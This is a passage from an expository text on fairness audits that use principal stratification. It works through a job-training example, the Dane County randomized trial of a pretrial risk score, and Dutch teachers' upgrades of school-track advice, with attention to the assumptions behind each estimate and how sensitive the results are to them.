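### Checking the estimates

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* notes that principal scores cannot be negative, so a negative estimate is evidence against the assumptions. Either the decision harms some people, contrary to monotonicity, or unrecorded differences between the treated and untreated have distorted the comparison. For instance, if an office reserves training places for its hardest cases, its trainees may do worse than people it turned away who look similar in the records. The auditor should check each kind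 of applicant separately, because a group's average can hide a negative estimate. Small negative estimates may be noise, and Ichino and colleagues round a few to zero, which is reasonable when the true value is plausibly close to zero.

A poor model can also distort the estimates. Ding and Lu check theirs by comparing covariates, because a treatment cannot change what people were like beforehand. An auditor can do something similar. Under monotonicity, everyone who found work without a place belongs to the "always succeeds" stratum. Their average age, for example, should match the average age of all refused applicants, weighted by each applicant's estimated score for that stratum. If it does not, she needs a more flexible model. Another safeguard is a "doubly robust" estimator, which combines a model of outcomes with a model of who gets a place. Imbens and Xu explain that in large samples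 it gives the right answer if either model is correct.

Sometimes the records include no comparable people who received the other decision. If the office had given places to all 240 school finishers in Group B, nobody could tell from the records how many of them would have found work without one. The award rate in Group B's helped stratum would be 20% if all of them would have, and 66% if none would have. A regression model would still produce a single figure by extrapolating. Imbens and Xu recommend dropping people who have no counterparts with the other decision, which they found mattered more than the choice of method in data with little overlap. The audit then covers only the people who remain, which is a serious limitation if most of those dropped come from one protected group.

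Estimated award rates for small strata are sensitive to error because the stratum's share is the denominator. If an estimated 3% of a group is in the helped stratum and 1.2% of the group is both in that stratum and in training, the estimated award rate is 40%. If the stratum's true share is 2%, the rate is 60%. An error of one percentage point in m₁ is enough to cause this difference, and few models of employment are accurate to within one point.

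The auditor can use the bootstrap to estimate sampling error. She draws a sample of applicants from her files with replacement, repeats the whole procedure from the model onwards, and does this perhaps 1,000 times to see how much the gap varies. If one person or institution makes many of the decisions, she should resample decision-makers, along with all their applicants, instead of individual applicants. Ichino and colleagues, for example, resample whole schools. In the employment office, the 95% interval for the 20-point gap would run from about 11 to 29 points. With only 100 applicants in each group, it would be about three times as wide and would include zero. These intervals don't account for the possibility that the assumptions are wrong.

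Placebo tests give some evidence on unconfoundedness. The auditor repeats the comparison with an outcome that the decision could not have affected, such as whether applicants had a job two years before they applied, and leaves that variable out of X for the test. If trainees and refused applicants with the same records had different employment rates even then, they probably differ in ways that the records don't include.

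Imbens and Xu show why agreement between methods cannot replace this test. They reanalyzed an American job training experiment from the 1970s, replacing its control group with people from a general survey and adjusting for recorded differences. After they removed people without close counterparts, their estimates of the effect on men's later earnings all clustered around the experiment's figure of $1,911. But the same methods also gave large negative "effects" on the men's earnings before the programme began. With a different survey, the estimated effects were all negative, whereas the experiment gave a small positive figure.

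The average estimates also looked better than the estimates for particular groups of men. In the first survey, before any trimming, one method came close to the experimental average, but its estimates for men with different characteristics ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, compared with −$236 to $3,817 in the experiment. This matters for a fairness audit, which needs accurate effects within each protected group.

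### How wrong would the assumptions have to be?

Neither assumption can be proved from the records, so Ding and Lu argue that such analyses should always include a sensitivity analysis, which shows how the results change as the assumptions fail by larger amounts.

A simple way to check how much the result depends on unconfoundedness is to calculate how large a violation would remove the gap. The auditor estimated that 150 of Group A's 450 trainees, or 33%, would have found work without the course. Suppose that caseworkers favoured applicants who seemed employable, so that the true number was higher. If her other estimates are right, the award rate in Group A's helped stratum falls to Group B's 40% only when the number reaches 283, or 63%. Someone who knows the office can judge whether its caseworkers are likely to have picked that many people who did not need help. For judges' decisions,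 *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* uses a formal model that varies the correlation between unrecorded influences on the decision and those on the stratum.

To relax monotonicity, Ding and Lu vary the ratio ξ of harmed people to helped people. The helped share becomes (m₁ − m₀) / (1 − ξ). With ξ = 0.2 in Group A, 50% of people are helped and 10% harmed. Their method uses the same ratio for all covariate values, which would not work here because the course can have harmed only non-finishers. Every school finisher who took it found work.

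The auditor can instead vary the number of non-finishers the course would harm. This number can be anything up to 120 in Group A and 80 in Group B, the numbers who would find work without the course. If places are still unrelated to strata among people with the same record, the award rate in the helped stratum is between 51% and 60% in Group A and between 36% and 40% in Group B. These ranges do not overlap, so the finding of bias holds however much monotonicity is violated. The finding of equal rates among people who always succeed is less certain. Their rate could be anywhere from 50% to 70% in either group, and the true gap could be as large as 20 points in either direction.

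Sometimes other data can replace part of the unconfoundedness assumption. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Byun, Sam and colleagues, 2024) covers cases such as the release of a new treatment, where records exist from before anyone could receive it. Those records show people's risk without treatment, unaffected by choices about whom to treat. Byun and colleagues use them to bound how often high-risk people in each group receive the treatment, even if decision-makers relied on information missing from the records.

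The employment office could do the same with applicants from the years before the course existed, if neither the applicants nor the job market had changed much since. Their employment rates would give m₀ for each group. The award rate among people who always succeed can be calculated from m₀, since its formula does not involve m₁. So can the number of helped people who got places, which is the number in work minus the number who would have been in work anyway. The auditor would still need m₁ to know how many of the people turned away could have been helped by the course.

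## Auditing with an experiment: a risk score shown to judges

If a court decided by lottery whom to hold before trial, an auditor could estimate offending rates under each decision without assuming unconfoundedness. No court will do that, but a court can randomize whether its judges see a piece of information. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave judges a computed risk score in about half of cases and left every decision to the judges. This kind of experiment gives good evidence about whether the score changed decisions. With further assumptions, it can also show for which groups of defendants they changed and whether the change was fair.

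### How the experiment worked

After an arrest in Dane County, a judge (called a commissioner there) holds a short hearing and sets the terms on which the arrestee can go home before trial. The judge usually sets a "signature bond", which means the arrestee signs a promise to return to court and pays nothing. The alternative is cash bail, which the arrestee must deposit before leaving jail.

The Public Safety Assessment uses an arrestee's criminal history and age, but not race or sex. It gives scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new offence, and flags an elevated risk of a new violent offence. A formula combines these with other factors, such as the charges, into a recommendation that the judge can ignore.

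A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival. Court staff calculated scores for all of them, but the judge received a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them only if the case number was even. No one but the clerk knew the next number, so prosecutors could not time a charge to get an even one.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* covers 1,891 people arrested in the first year and counts only each person's first case. The judge gave 75% of them a signature bond, set bail of up to $1,000 for 14%, and set higher bail for the rest. Within a year, 29% had missed a court date, 28% had committed a new offence and 6% had committed a new violent offence.

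### The effect of the score within a stratum

Let Z be 1 if the judge sees the score and 0 if not. Each case then has two potential decisions, D(1) with the score and D(0) without it. (The number in D(1) refers to the score, whereas the number in Y(1) refers to the decision.) To begin with, treat the decision as a choice between cash bail, D = 1, and a signature bond, D = 0. The average principal causal effect, or APCE, is the change that the score makes to the bail rate within one stratum:

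APCE = Pr(D(1) = 1 | R) − Pr(D(0) = 1 | R).

A useful score should raise the bail rate for preventable arrestees and lower it for safe ones. For risky arrestees, it is less clear whether the rate should go up or down. The overall effect of the score on bail could be zero even if the score worked perfectly, because the changes in different strata can cancel out.

The definition relies on the exclusion restriction, which is the assumption that the score affects an arrestee's behaviour only by way of the judge's decision. If Y(z, d) is the outcome given score condition z and decision d, the assumption is

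Y(0, d) = Y(1, d) for each d.

It is plausible that the printout affects an arrestee's behaviour only through the bail decision, because the arrestee would hardly care whether the judge had a printout and might not know. But the study looks only at bail, and *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommendation that also covered supervision. If the printout led a judge to order more frequent check-ins and leave bail unchanged, the arrestee might behave differently, and the analysis would not account for the change in supervision. Prosecutors and defence lawyers also saw the printout.

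The score in one case must also not influence decisions in others. A judge who has read hundreds of printouts might start to apply the same reasoning to cases without one. The researchers tested whether decisions varied with the share of scored cases on the previous hearing date and found no sign that they did (p = 0.71). Their simulations suggest that the test would reliably detect only large effects, such as one that multiplied the odds of a harsher decision by 2.7. It would also miss gradual learning, which does not depend on the cases heard on the previous date.

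### What randomization shows without unconfoundedness

Suppose that monotonicity holds, so that cash bail never causes anyone to miss court. Then anyone who gets cash bail and still misses court must be risky, and anyone who gets a signature bond and appears must be safe. The score cannot change whether risky or safe people appear, so any change in the overall rate of missed court dates must come from preventable arrestees. Since even and odd case numbers produce the same mix of strata, apart from chance, the two halves of the experiment can be compared directly:

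- APCE for risky people = rise in the share who get bail and miss court / share who are risky
- APCE for safe people = fall in the share who get a signature bond and appear / share who are safe
- APCE for preventable people = fall in the share who miss court / share who are preventable

We do not know the shares on the right, but they are positive, so we can identify the direction of each effect even if the judge relied on information that researchers never saw.

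The study's published counts for missed court dates show how this works:

| | Without the score (943 cases) | With the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail, missed court | 58 (6.2%) | 61 (6.4%) |
| Cash bail, appeared | 180 (19.1%) | 182 (19.2%) |
| Signature bond, missed court | 218 (23.1%) | 221 (23.3%) |
| Signature bond, appeared | 487 (51.6%) | 484 (51.1%) |

The counts also limit the size of each stratum. At least 6.4% of arrestees are risky, because that many missed court despite bail. At most 29.3% are, because no more than that missed court in the half without the score. Similar reasoning gives limits for the other strata, and dividing by them gives a range for each effect:

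| Stratum | Observed change, in points | Possible share of arrestees | APCE, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | +0.3 | 6% to 29% | +1 to +4 |
| Safe | +0.6 | 52% to 70% | about +1 |
| Preventable | −0.5 | 0.5% to 42% | −1 to −100 |

The last range is so wide because preventable arrestees may be very rare. If they are only 0.5% of the total, the score must have moved every one of them from cash bail to a signature bond.

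If we ignore sampling error, these figures mean that the score made decisions slightly worse, with more bail for safe people and less for preventable ones. But the observed changes have margins of error of two to five points, so this experiment cannot establish even their directions. "Identified" means only that a large enough experiment would reveal the effects.

### What unconfoundedness adds

To get a single figure for each effect, the researchers also assume unconfoundedness, both with the score and without it. They can then estimate principal scores, as in an audit of records, and weight each case by them. With e(X) for the principal score of some stratum, the weight is w(X) = e(X) / (average of e(X)), and

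APCE = E[w(X)D | Z = 1] − E[w(X)D | Z = 0],

where E stands for an average over cases.

Suppose that half of arrestees have missed court before and half have not:

| | Missed court before | Never missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being preventable | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of being safe | 40% | 80% |
| Effect of the score on the bail rate, in points | +8 | −6 |

The average chance of being preventable is 20%, so the weights for that stratum are 30/20 = 1.5 and 10/20 = 0.5. For the safe stratum they are 40/60 and 80/60. The effects are

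preventable: (0.5 × 1.5 × 8) − (0.5 × 0.5 × 6) = +4.5 points

safe: (0.5 × 40/60 × 8) − (0.5 × 80/60 × 6) = −1.3 points.

The overall bail rate rises by just 1 point, but the score moves decisions in the right direction in both strata.

The estimated effects differ between strata only because of the recorded characteristics. If the researchers had recorded none, they would have estimated the same effect of +1 point in every stratum, just as an audit without covariates measures only overall parity.

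### Three levels of bail

The study's main analysis uses three decisions, coded 0 for a signature bond, 1 for bail of up to $1,000 and 2 for higher bail. Monotonicity now means that a harsher decision never causes a bad outcome that would not have happened under a milder one. This assumption could fail if, for example, an arrestee stole to replace the money spent on bail.

With that assumption there are four strata, which the researchers number by the mildest decision that prevents the bad outcome:

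| Stratum | R | (Y(2), Y(1), Y(0)) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Easily preventable | 1 | (0, 0, 1) |
| Preventable | 2 | (0, 1, 1) |
| Risky | 3 | (1, 1, 1) |

The principal score for the easily preventable stratum is the rate of bad outcomes after a signature bond minus the rate after low bail, among people with the same characteristics. For the preventable stratum, it is the rate after low bail minus the rate after high bail.

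These strata describe how people respond to bail, not to detention. The two differ because some arrestees pay bail and go home. Others are given signature bonds but stay in jail because another authority, such as the immigration service, has asked for them to be held. "Risky" here means that a person would miss court even with bail set above $1,000.

For missed court dates, the researchers estimated that 67% of arrestees were safe, 6% easily preventable, 7% preventable and 20% risky. For new violent offences, they estimated that more than 90% were safe. The missed-court figures now look out of date. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used an updated version of the data with the same number of cases, in which only 18% of arrestees missed court. Risky people miss court whatever the judge decides, so they can be at most 18% of arrestees in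 the updated data, and the 20% estimate is too high for it.

### How the score changed decisions

The score had little overall effect on bail in any stratum when the outcome was a missed court date or a new offence. Seeing the score seemed to make judges somewhat more lenient to women in all four strata, so it did not help them distinguish women who needed bail from women who did not. For new violent offences, decisions became harsher for men in the three higher-risk strata and barely changed for safe men, which is closer to what the score's designers would want. The effects were small, and *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* calls the evidence suggestive at best.

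The experiment's counts give some reason to doubt the estimates. If the score made judges harsher towards people whose violent offences bail would prevent, it should have reduced violent offending. The rate of violent offending was 6.3% with the score and 5.2% without it. That gap is within sampling error, so it does not refute the estimates, but it shows that they come from the statistical model and not from the randomization.

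The conflict is sharper for arrestees aged 29 to 35. The model's estimates suggest that the score led to harsher decisions for them in all strata, especially the higher-risk strata for violent offences. Yet violent offences appear to have increased in this age group, and the increase is marginally significant. Under monotonicity and the exclusion restriction, harsher decisions cannot cause more offences, so either one of these results is due to chance or at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

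### Did the score make decisions less fair?

To measure unfairness in a stratum, the researchers take the largest gap between groups in the chance of receiving a decision at least as harsh as d:

Δᵣ(z) = max |Pr(D(z) ≥ d | A = a, R = r) − Pr(D(z) ≥ d | A = a′, R = r)|,

where the maximum is over pairs of groups a and a′ and levels of bail d. They calculate it with the score, Δᵣ(1), and without it, Δᵣ(0). If Δᵣ(1) − Δᵣ(0) is positive, the score has made decisions in that stratum less fair. In Dane County the largest gap always concerned whether the judge set any cash bail at all, so Δ is simply the difference between the groups' bail rates. The comparison of the two values is more informative than either alone, since Δ is never negative and random noise will make it positive even for a perfectly fair judge.

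Without the score, judges already seemed more likely to set bail for men than for women in the same stratum. The score appeared to widen this gap. The increase was statistically significant for new violent offences in all strata except the safe one. Among men, the score had no significant effect on the gap between white and non-white arrestees. (The analysis by race leaves out the 400 women, of whom 154 were non-white.)

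The published counts allow a simpler comparison that does not depend on any model:

| | Cash bail without the score | Cash bail with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 41 of 196 (21%) | 33 of 204 (16%) |
| Men | 197 of 747 (26%) | 210 of 744 (28%) |
| White men | 92 of 381 (24%) | 100 of 376 (27%) |
| Non-white men | 105 of 366 (29%) | 110 of 368 (30%) |

The gap between men and women grew from about 5 points to 12, but the 95% margin of error for this increase is about 9 points either way, so we cannot conclude from the randomized comparison alone that the overall gap widened. The stronger finding for violent offences depends on the model and on unconfoundedness. The comparison by race is no more precise, and even if no change was detected, the judges may not have been treating the races equally to begin with.

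A wider gap also does not show that judges reacted to sex itself. The researchers warn that other characteristics associated with sex or race could explain their findings. For instance, if women in a given stratum tend to have shorter criminal records, a judge who relies more on records will treat them more leniently, even though the score does not use sex.

### Allowing for what the judge knew

The judge knew things that the data do not record, such as the police account of the arrest. To see how much this missing information could matter, the researchers use a model with two hidden scales, one for how harsh the judge is inclined to be and one for how risky the arrestee is:

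D* = (effects of the score and recorded characteristics) + ε₁

R* = (effects of recorded characteristics) + ε₂

The decision becomes harsher as D* crosses a series of thresholds, and R* determines the stratum in the same way. The terms ε₁ and ε₂ stand for everything unrecorded, and ρ is their correlation. Unconfoundedness corresponds to ρ = 0. A positive ρ means that judges tend to be harsher with people who are riskier than their records suggest, as one would expect if the police account is informative.

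The data cannot determine ρ, so the researchers repeated the analysis with values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3. The results were largely the same, except that the estimates for women became very uncertain at higher values, particularly for violent offences. The sample contained only 109 violent offences, few of them committed by women. The evidence is therefore weakest for violent offences by women, on which the finding of a wider gender gap depends most. A correlation of 0.3 is also only moderate, since it means that the unrecorded influences on the decision explain 9% of the variation in unrecorded risk. A detailed police account might explain more.

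Stensrud, Didelez and Sarvet (2023), in *Discussion of ‘Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making’*, raise a deeper objection, that the effects within strata rest on notions and assumptions "for which we cannot ever obtain empirical evidence". This continues Didelez and Dawid's argument about whether strata exist at all. The sensitivity analysis cannot answer the objection, because its model assumes that the strata exist, whatever the value of ρ.

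### The final results

The researchers called their results preliminary because they had only the first year of data from a trial that enrolled people from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Griffin and colleagues summarized the results of the whole trial in January 2024. The score shifted decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among arrestees who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new offence, 45% got a signature bond when the judge saw the score, compared with 58% when the judge did not.

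These shifts made no detectable difference to anything else. With the score, 28% of arrestees committed a new offence, and without it 27% did. Missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either. The summary gives no results by sex, so the evidence for the wider gender gap still comes from the preliminary data.

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations as best guesses. The score may have been poor at separating high-risk from low-risk arrestees in Dane County, and bail itself may rarely change behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would misbehave with a lighter bail decision but not with a stricter one.

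If the second explanation is right, even an excellent score could achieve little. If the score raised the bail rate by 13 points among the 5% of arrestees who respond to bail, new offences would fall by 0.05 × 13 = 0.65 points, which is too small for a trial of this size to detect. For the other 95% or so, bail would not affect whether they offend or appear in court, so fairness would mainly concern who has to find the money or stay in jail.

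### Using only the outcome under release

Four of the original study's five researchers later helped develop a method with weaker assumptions. The method, presented in the published version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), considers only Y(0), what an arrestee would do if given a signature bond. A signature bond is a false negative if the arrestee then offends or misses court, and cash bail is a false positive if the arrestee would have done neither with a signature bond.

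False negatives can be identified from the records, but false positives can't, because nobody sees what a person given bail would have done without it. Randomization still makes it possible to estimate how the score changes the share of false positives. Apart from chance, the same share of people in each half of the experiment would cause no trouble with a signature bond. So if the score reduces the share who get a signature bond and cause no trouble, it must increase the share of false positives by the same amount.

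In the earlier table for missed court dates, false negatives rise from 23.1% to 23.3% when the judge is shown the score. The share who get a signature bond and appear falls from 51.6% to 51.1%, so false positives rise by 0.6 points, calculated from the unrounded figures. Overall, the judge's error rate rises by about 0.8 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. This calculation requires the exclusion restriction but not monotonicity or unconfoundedness.

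Using updated data and adjusting for recorded characteristics, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score did not significantly change the judge's error rate for new offences, overall or among white, non-white, female or male arrestees. The 2024 preprint reports the same result for missed court dates and new violent offences. Both analyses cover only about 40% of the cases in the trial.

The method can also estimate what would happen if the court always followed the recommendation. No arrestee in the experiment received that treatment, so the method gives a range. Among cases without the score, the judge gave a signature bond to 195 people for whom the formula recommended cash bail, and set cash bail for 89 people for whom it recommended a signature bond. Suppose 145 of the 195 caused no trouble. Following the formula would turn these 145 into false positives and eliminate at most 89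 of the judge's false positives. It would therefore produce at least 56 more false positives than the judge did.

The estimates show that following the recommendations would lead to substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge's own decisions, with no clear reduction in false negatives. For new offences, the judge's decisions are better if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond that leads to an offence. For new violent offences, a ratio of 0.35 is enough. The recommendations are not clearly better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, also recommended more unnecessary bail than the judge imposed, but it is much weaker than current models.

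The method makes weaker assumptions but uses a cruder definition of a good decision. Like counterfactual equalized odds, it ignores what would happen if the person were detained, and Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that whether a decision is right may depend on both potential outcomes. In Imai and Jiang's table, the method would count detaining 190 members of Group A as correct, although detention prevents an offence by only 70 of them. It would also count detaining a safe person and detaining a backlash person as the same kind of error, even though the second causes an offence. If only one arrestee in twenty responds to bail, many of the Dane County bail decisions that the method counts as correct achieved nothing.

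The method also shows only whether the score increased or reduced errors in each racial group, not how many false positives there were without it. An auditor who wants to know whether the judge treated the groups equally without the score still has to assume unconfoundedness or accept a range of answers, because the experiment randomized the score and not the bail decision.

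## Auditing who gets an opportunity: school track advice in the Netherlands

A national rule about test scores created something close to an experiment on Dutch primary school teachers. At about age 12, Dutch children enter one of five secondary tracks. Three are vocational, and the other two, havo and vwo, lead to higher education. The primary teacher recommends a track, or a mix of two neighbouring ones, and secondary schools cannot normally place a pupil higher than recommended.

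In the years that Ichino and colleagues study, teachers made a provisional recommendation in March, and pupils then sat a computer-marked national test. If a pupil's score pointed to a harder track, the teacher had to reconsider the recommendation and could either upgrade it or leave it unchanged, but a poor score could not lower it.

The study compares pupils who scored exactly at the cutoff for an upgrade with pupils who missed it by one point. For a pupil with a provisional recommendation of havo, for example, the cutoff was 540 on a scale from 501 to 550. A pupil who scored 540 could move up, while one who scored 539 normally could not. The data cover children who started secondary school in 2015 and 2016, about 27,700 of whom scored at their cutoff or one point below.

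Let Z be 1 for a pupil at the cutoff and 0 for a pupil one point below. D is 1 if the teacher upgrades the pupil, and Y is 1 if the pupil eventually graduates from a harder track than the one provisionally recommended. The strata are the usual ones under new names:

| (Y(1), Y(0)) | Name in the study | Finishes the harder track | General name |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Helpable | Only if upgraded | Helped |
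| (1, 1) | Always high | Either way | Always succeeds |
| (0, 0) | Always low | Neither way | Never succeeds |
| (0, 1) | Rebel | Only if not upgraded | Harmed |

Ichino and colleagues assume that there are no rebels. This seems safe, since *The quality of school track assignment decisions by teachers* (de Ree, Oosterveen and Webbink, 2023) allowed for rebels at the same cutoffs and found no strong evidence of any.

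A teacher learns almost as much about a child from a score of 539 as from a score of 540, so the comparison measures the effect of permission to upgrade much more than the effect of seeing a test result. Ichino and colleagues accept that they cannot use this design to compare advice given with and without test scores.

### One point as a lottery

The design relies on local randomization, the assumption that, among similar pupils very close to a cutoff, chance alone determines who reaches it. For example, one lucky guess can turn a 539 into a 540. Many studies of cutoffs instead assume that average outcomes change smoothly with the score, and extend the trend on each side up to the cutoff. That is awkward for a test marked in whole points, because no pupil scores between 539 and 540.

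The assumption applies only among pupils with the same provisional recommendation whose teachers are equally strict. A strict teacher may recommend havo for a child whom a lenient one would send to vwo, so a strict teacher's havo pupils are more able on average. They are more likely to reach the cutoff, and also more likely to finish the harder track whether or not they reach it. The data do not record strictness, so Ichino and colleagues adjust for the share of pupils at each school who scored above their cutoffs. A high share suggests that the school's teachers made low recommendations.

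If luck decides who reaches the cutoff, pupils on either side should have similar backgrounds. Ichino and colleagues compared nine characteristics, including sex, immigrant origin, household income and mother's education, for each of eight provisional recommendations in both years. Only one of the 144 comparisons showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of tests. This correction reduces false alarms but also makes real imbalances harder to detect. Adding the nine characteristics to the analysis hardly changed the results, which is more reassuring. De Ree and colleagues also found similar backgrounds on both sides, and no jump in the number of pupils at the cutoffs. A jump might have suggested that someone was raising pupils' scores to reach the cutoffs.

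### Who moved up

Even at the cutoff, teachers upgraded few pupils, between 3.5% and 20% depending on the track and year. This may be partly because pupils had already applied to secondary schools by then. Below the cutoff, teachers made exceptions for at most 2.4% of pupils. The study's tables imply that, with all tracks combined, reaching the cutoff raised the upgrade rate by about 10 percentage points. About half of the additional upgrades went to pupils who finished the harder track.

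As in the Dane County study, Ichino and colleagues find the effect within each stratum (the APCE) by dividing an observed change by the stratum's share of pupils:

| Stratum | Observed change | Share of pupils | Effect on the upgrade rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpable | 4.4-point rise in pupils who finish the harder track | 4% to 68% | 6.5 to 100 |
| Always high | 1.5-point fall in pupils who finish it without an upgrade | about 26% | 5.6 to 5.7 |
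| Always low | 5.1-point rise in pupils who get an upgrade but do not finish it | 6% to 69% | 7 to 90 |

Researchers can estimate the share of always-high pupils almost exactly because very few pupils below the cutoff got an upgrade. Without an upgrade, only always-high pupils finish the harder track, so researchers can count them. The remaining 74% or so finished the lower track. Each of them is either helpable or always low, and researchers could tell which only if the pupil had been upgraded.

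The two effects cannot both be at their minimums of 6.5 and 7 points. If 68% of pupils are helpable, the effect on them is 6.5 points, but about 6% of pupils are always low and the effect on them is about 90 points. If the two strata are equal in size, the effects are about 12 and 14 points. Readers who see "at least 6%" beside "at least 7%" could easily think that the harm and the benefit might both be that small.

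The estimate for always-high pupils has a different problem. Every additional upgrade goes to a pupil in one of the three strata, so the three observed changes should add up to the rise in the upgrade rate. For pupils with a provisional recommendation of havo, that rate rose by about 6.4 points. Ichino and colleagues attribute 3.5 points to helpable pupils and 4.9 to always-low pupils, which leaves −2.0 for always-high pupils. They treat this figure as probable noise and replace it with zero. Without that and a few smaller replacements, the estimated effect on always-high pupils across all tracks would be about 2.5 points instead of 5.6.

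### Can a good score help without an upgrade?

A failed assumption, rather than noise, may be the explanation. The method relies on the exclusion restriction, which here means that reaching the cutoff affects graduation only through the teacher's recommendation. But a child who reaches the cutoff may gain confidence, and her parents may push for a move to a harder track later. More pupils at the cutoff would then finish that track without an upgrade, and the method would wrongly count them as always-high pupils whom teachers had failed to upgrade. That would lower the estimate for always-high pupils, possibly below zero.

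To estimate this direct effect, Ichino and colleagues look at pupils who would not get an upgrade on either side of the cutoff. At the cutoff these pupils are easy to find, because they are the ones whom teachers did not upgrade. Below it they are mixed with pupils whom the teacher would have upgraded if they had scored one more point. Principal ignorability is the assumption that these two kinds of pupil, if they have the same recorded characteristics, are equally likely to finish the harder track without an upgrade:

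Y(0) is independent of D(1), given D(0) = 0 and X.

Here D(1) is the teacher's decision at the cutoff and D(0) is the decision below it. With this assumption, the pupils below the cutoff show how the never-upgraded pupils would have done if they had just missed it. Ichino and colleagues also assume that the direct effect is the same for everyone.

In the 2015 cohort, reaching the cutoff appeared to raise the share of pupils who finished the harder track by 2.5 points even without an upgrade (standard error 0.7). Removing the direct effect in both cohorts changes the estimates considerably:

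| Effect on the upgrade rate, in points | With the exclusion restriction | With principal ignorability | With unconfoundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpable | at least 6.5 | at least 3.0 | 10.3 |
| Always high | 5.6 to 5.7 | 10.4 to 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Always low | at least 7.3 | at least 7.5 | 9.3 |

Ichino and colleagues conclude that their results are robust. The effects stay positive in all three strata, but the minimum for helpable pupils falls by more than half, and the estimate for always-high pupils almost doubles. "At least 3%" would be a safer summary of the effect for helpable pupils.

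Principal ignorability is questionable, because teachers presumably don't choose at random whom to upgrade. If they choose the pupils with the best prospects, the direct effect is larger than estimated and the benefit to helpable pupils is smaller. If they are good at spotting pupils who would otherwise be stuck in the lower track, both errors are reversed. The close agreement between the last two columns for always-high pupils is weak support for principal ignorability, since unconfoundedness is a very similar assumption about how teachers choose.

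De Ree and colleagues are more positive about the upgrades, finding that 50% to 90% of the pupils who started in a harder track because they reached the cutoff were helpable. The figures from Ichino and colleagues suggest about 44% with the exclusion restriction, and fewer without it. One likely reason for the difference is that de Ree and colleagues looked at which track pupils were in after four years. Some Dutch pupils finish one track and then move up to take a second diploma, so they may still look trapped in the lower track after four years but count as always high by graduation.

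### Are the misplaced pupils too high a price?

To weigh gains against losses, Ichino and colleagues give a loss of 1 to each pupil who could finish the harder track but does not get the recommendation, and a loss of ℓ to each upgraded pupil who cannot finish it:

Loss = Pr(D = 0, Y(1) = 1) + ℓ × Pr(D = 1, Y(1) = 0).

They argue that ℓ should be at most 1, because a misplaced pupil has to change track, while a helpable pupil without an upgrade may earn less for life. About half of the additional upgrades succeed, so permission to upgrade changes the loss by roughly −5 + 5ℓ points and does more good than harm if ℓ is below about 1.

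Ichino and colleagues test whether they can reject the claim that upgrades do no net harm. Across all tracks, they cannot reject it, even when ℓ = 1. This test puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to ban upgrades, and failing to reject the claim is not evidence that upgrades help.

The result is also less favourable for some tracks. For pupils with a provisional recommendation of havo, the largest group, upgrades do net harm by this test once ℓ exceeds about 0.3. Fewer than a quarter of the additional upgrades in this group led to a vwo diploma. Ichino and colleagues call the weights needed to reject upgrades implausibly high, but 0.3 is plausible. It means that a failed upgrade is about a third as bad as a missed one, and some missed upgrades involve always-high pupils, whose only loss is having to change track later.

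The success rate of upgrades in 2015 and 2016 may not apply today, because teachers now have less freedom to pick the pupils they believe in. Since 2023–24, schools have had to upgrade eligible pupils unless this would be against the pupils' interest. Dagblad010's *Leerlingen groep 8 krijgen vaker hoger schooladvies* (2026), a news report on official statistics, reports that 71% of eligible pupils were upgraded in 2024–25, compared with 29% before the change.

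### When the fairer system has the larger gap

Ichino and colleagues compare the groups' upgrade rates within each stratum, at the cutoff and below it:

| | One point below the cutoff | At the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrant origin | No significant gap | Teachers upgrade immigrants more, in every stratum |
| Low income, vocational tracks | Teachers upgrade low-income pupils slightly less | Teachers upgrade low-income pupils more |
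| Low income, academic tracks | No significant gap | No significant gap |
| Sex | No significant gap | No significant gap |

These estimates assume unconfoundedness, which is doubtful here. *Teacher bias or measurement error?* (2024) notes that Dutch teachers are expected to take motivation and classroom behaviour into account, and the data record neither. Immigrants' advantage in every stratum may also be a single finding repeated three times, because this method gives every stratum a similar rate when the covariates are weak. The estimates of 9.3, 10.3 and 10.9 points in the earlier table are close enough to suggest this has happened.

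If the gaps are real, however, teachers who are allowed to upgrade their recommendations fail the principal fairness test for immigrant origin, while teachers who are not allowed to upgrade them pass. Yet Ichino and colleagues conclude that access to test scores makes recommendations fairer to immigrants.

They have good reason to dismiss the zero below the cutoff, because the rules bar almost everyone there from an upgrade and teachers can hardly treat the groups differently. The small income gap probably reflects exceptions to the rules, and Ichino and colleagues suggest that richer parents may press harder for exceptions. None of this shows whether the provisional recommendations were fair.

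They argue that the new gap is fairer because teachers had underrated immigrant pupils in March, and the test then changed teachers' minds about these pupils more than about natives. They cite a large literature on biased recommendations, but their own analysis does not measure bias in March. It includes only pupils who already had the same provisional recommendation, so it leaves out comparable pupils whom the teacher had put in the harder track straight away.

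A made-up example shows why those missing pupils matter. Take 100 natives and 100 immigrants who would all finish havo, but only if their final recommendation is havo:

| | Natives | Immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher recommends havo in March | 70 | 60 |
| Teacher upgrades the pupil after the test | 3 of 30 (10%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Final recommendation is havo | 73 | 68 |

The upgrades are unequal, but they reduce the gap from 10 points to 5. If the teacher had recommended havo to 70 pupils in each group in March, the same upgrade rates would have given 73 natives and 76 immigrants the final recommendation, creating a gap. An auditor who sees only the middle row cannot tell whether the upgrades reduced a gap or created one.

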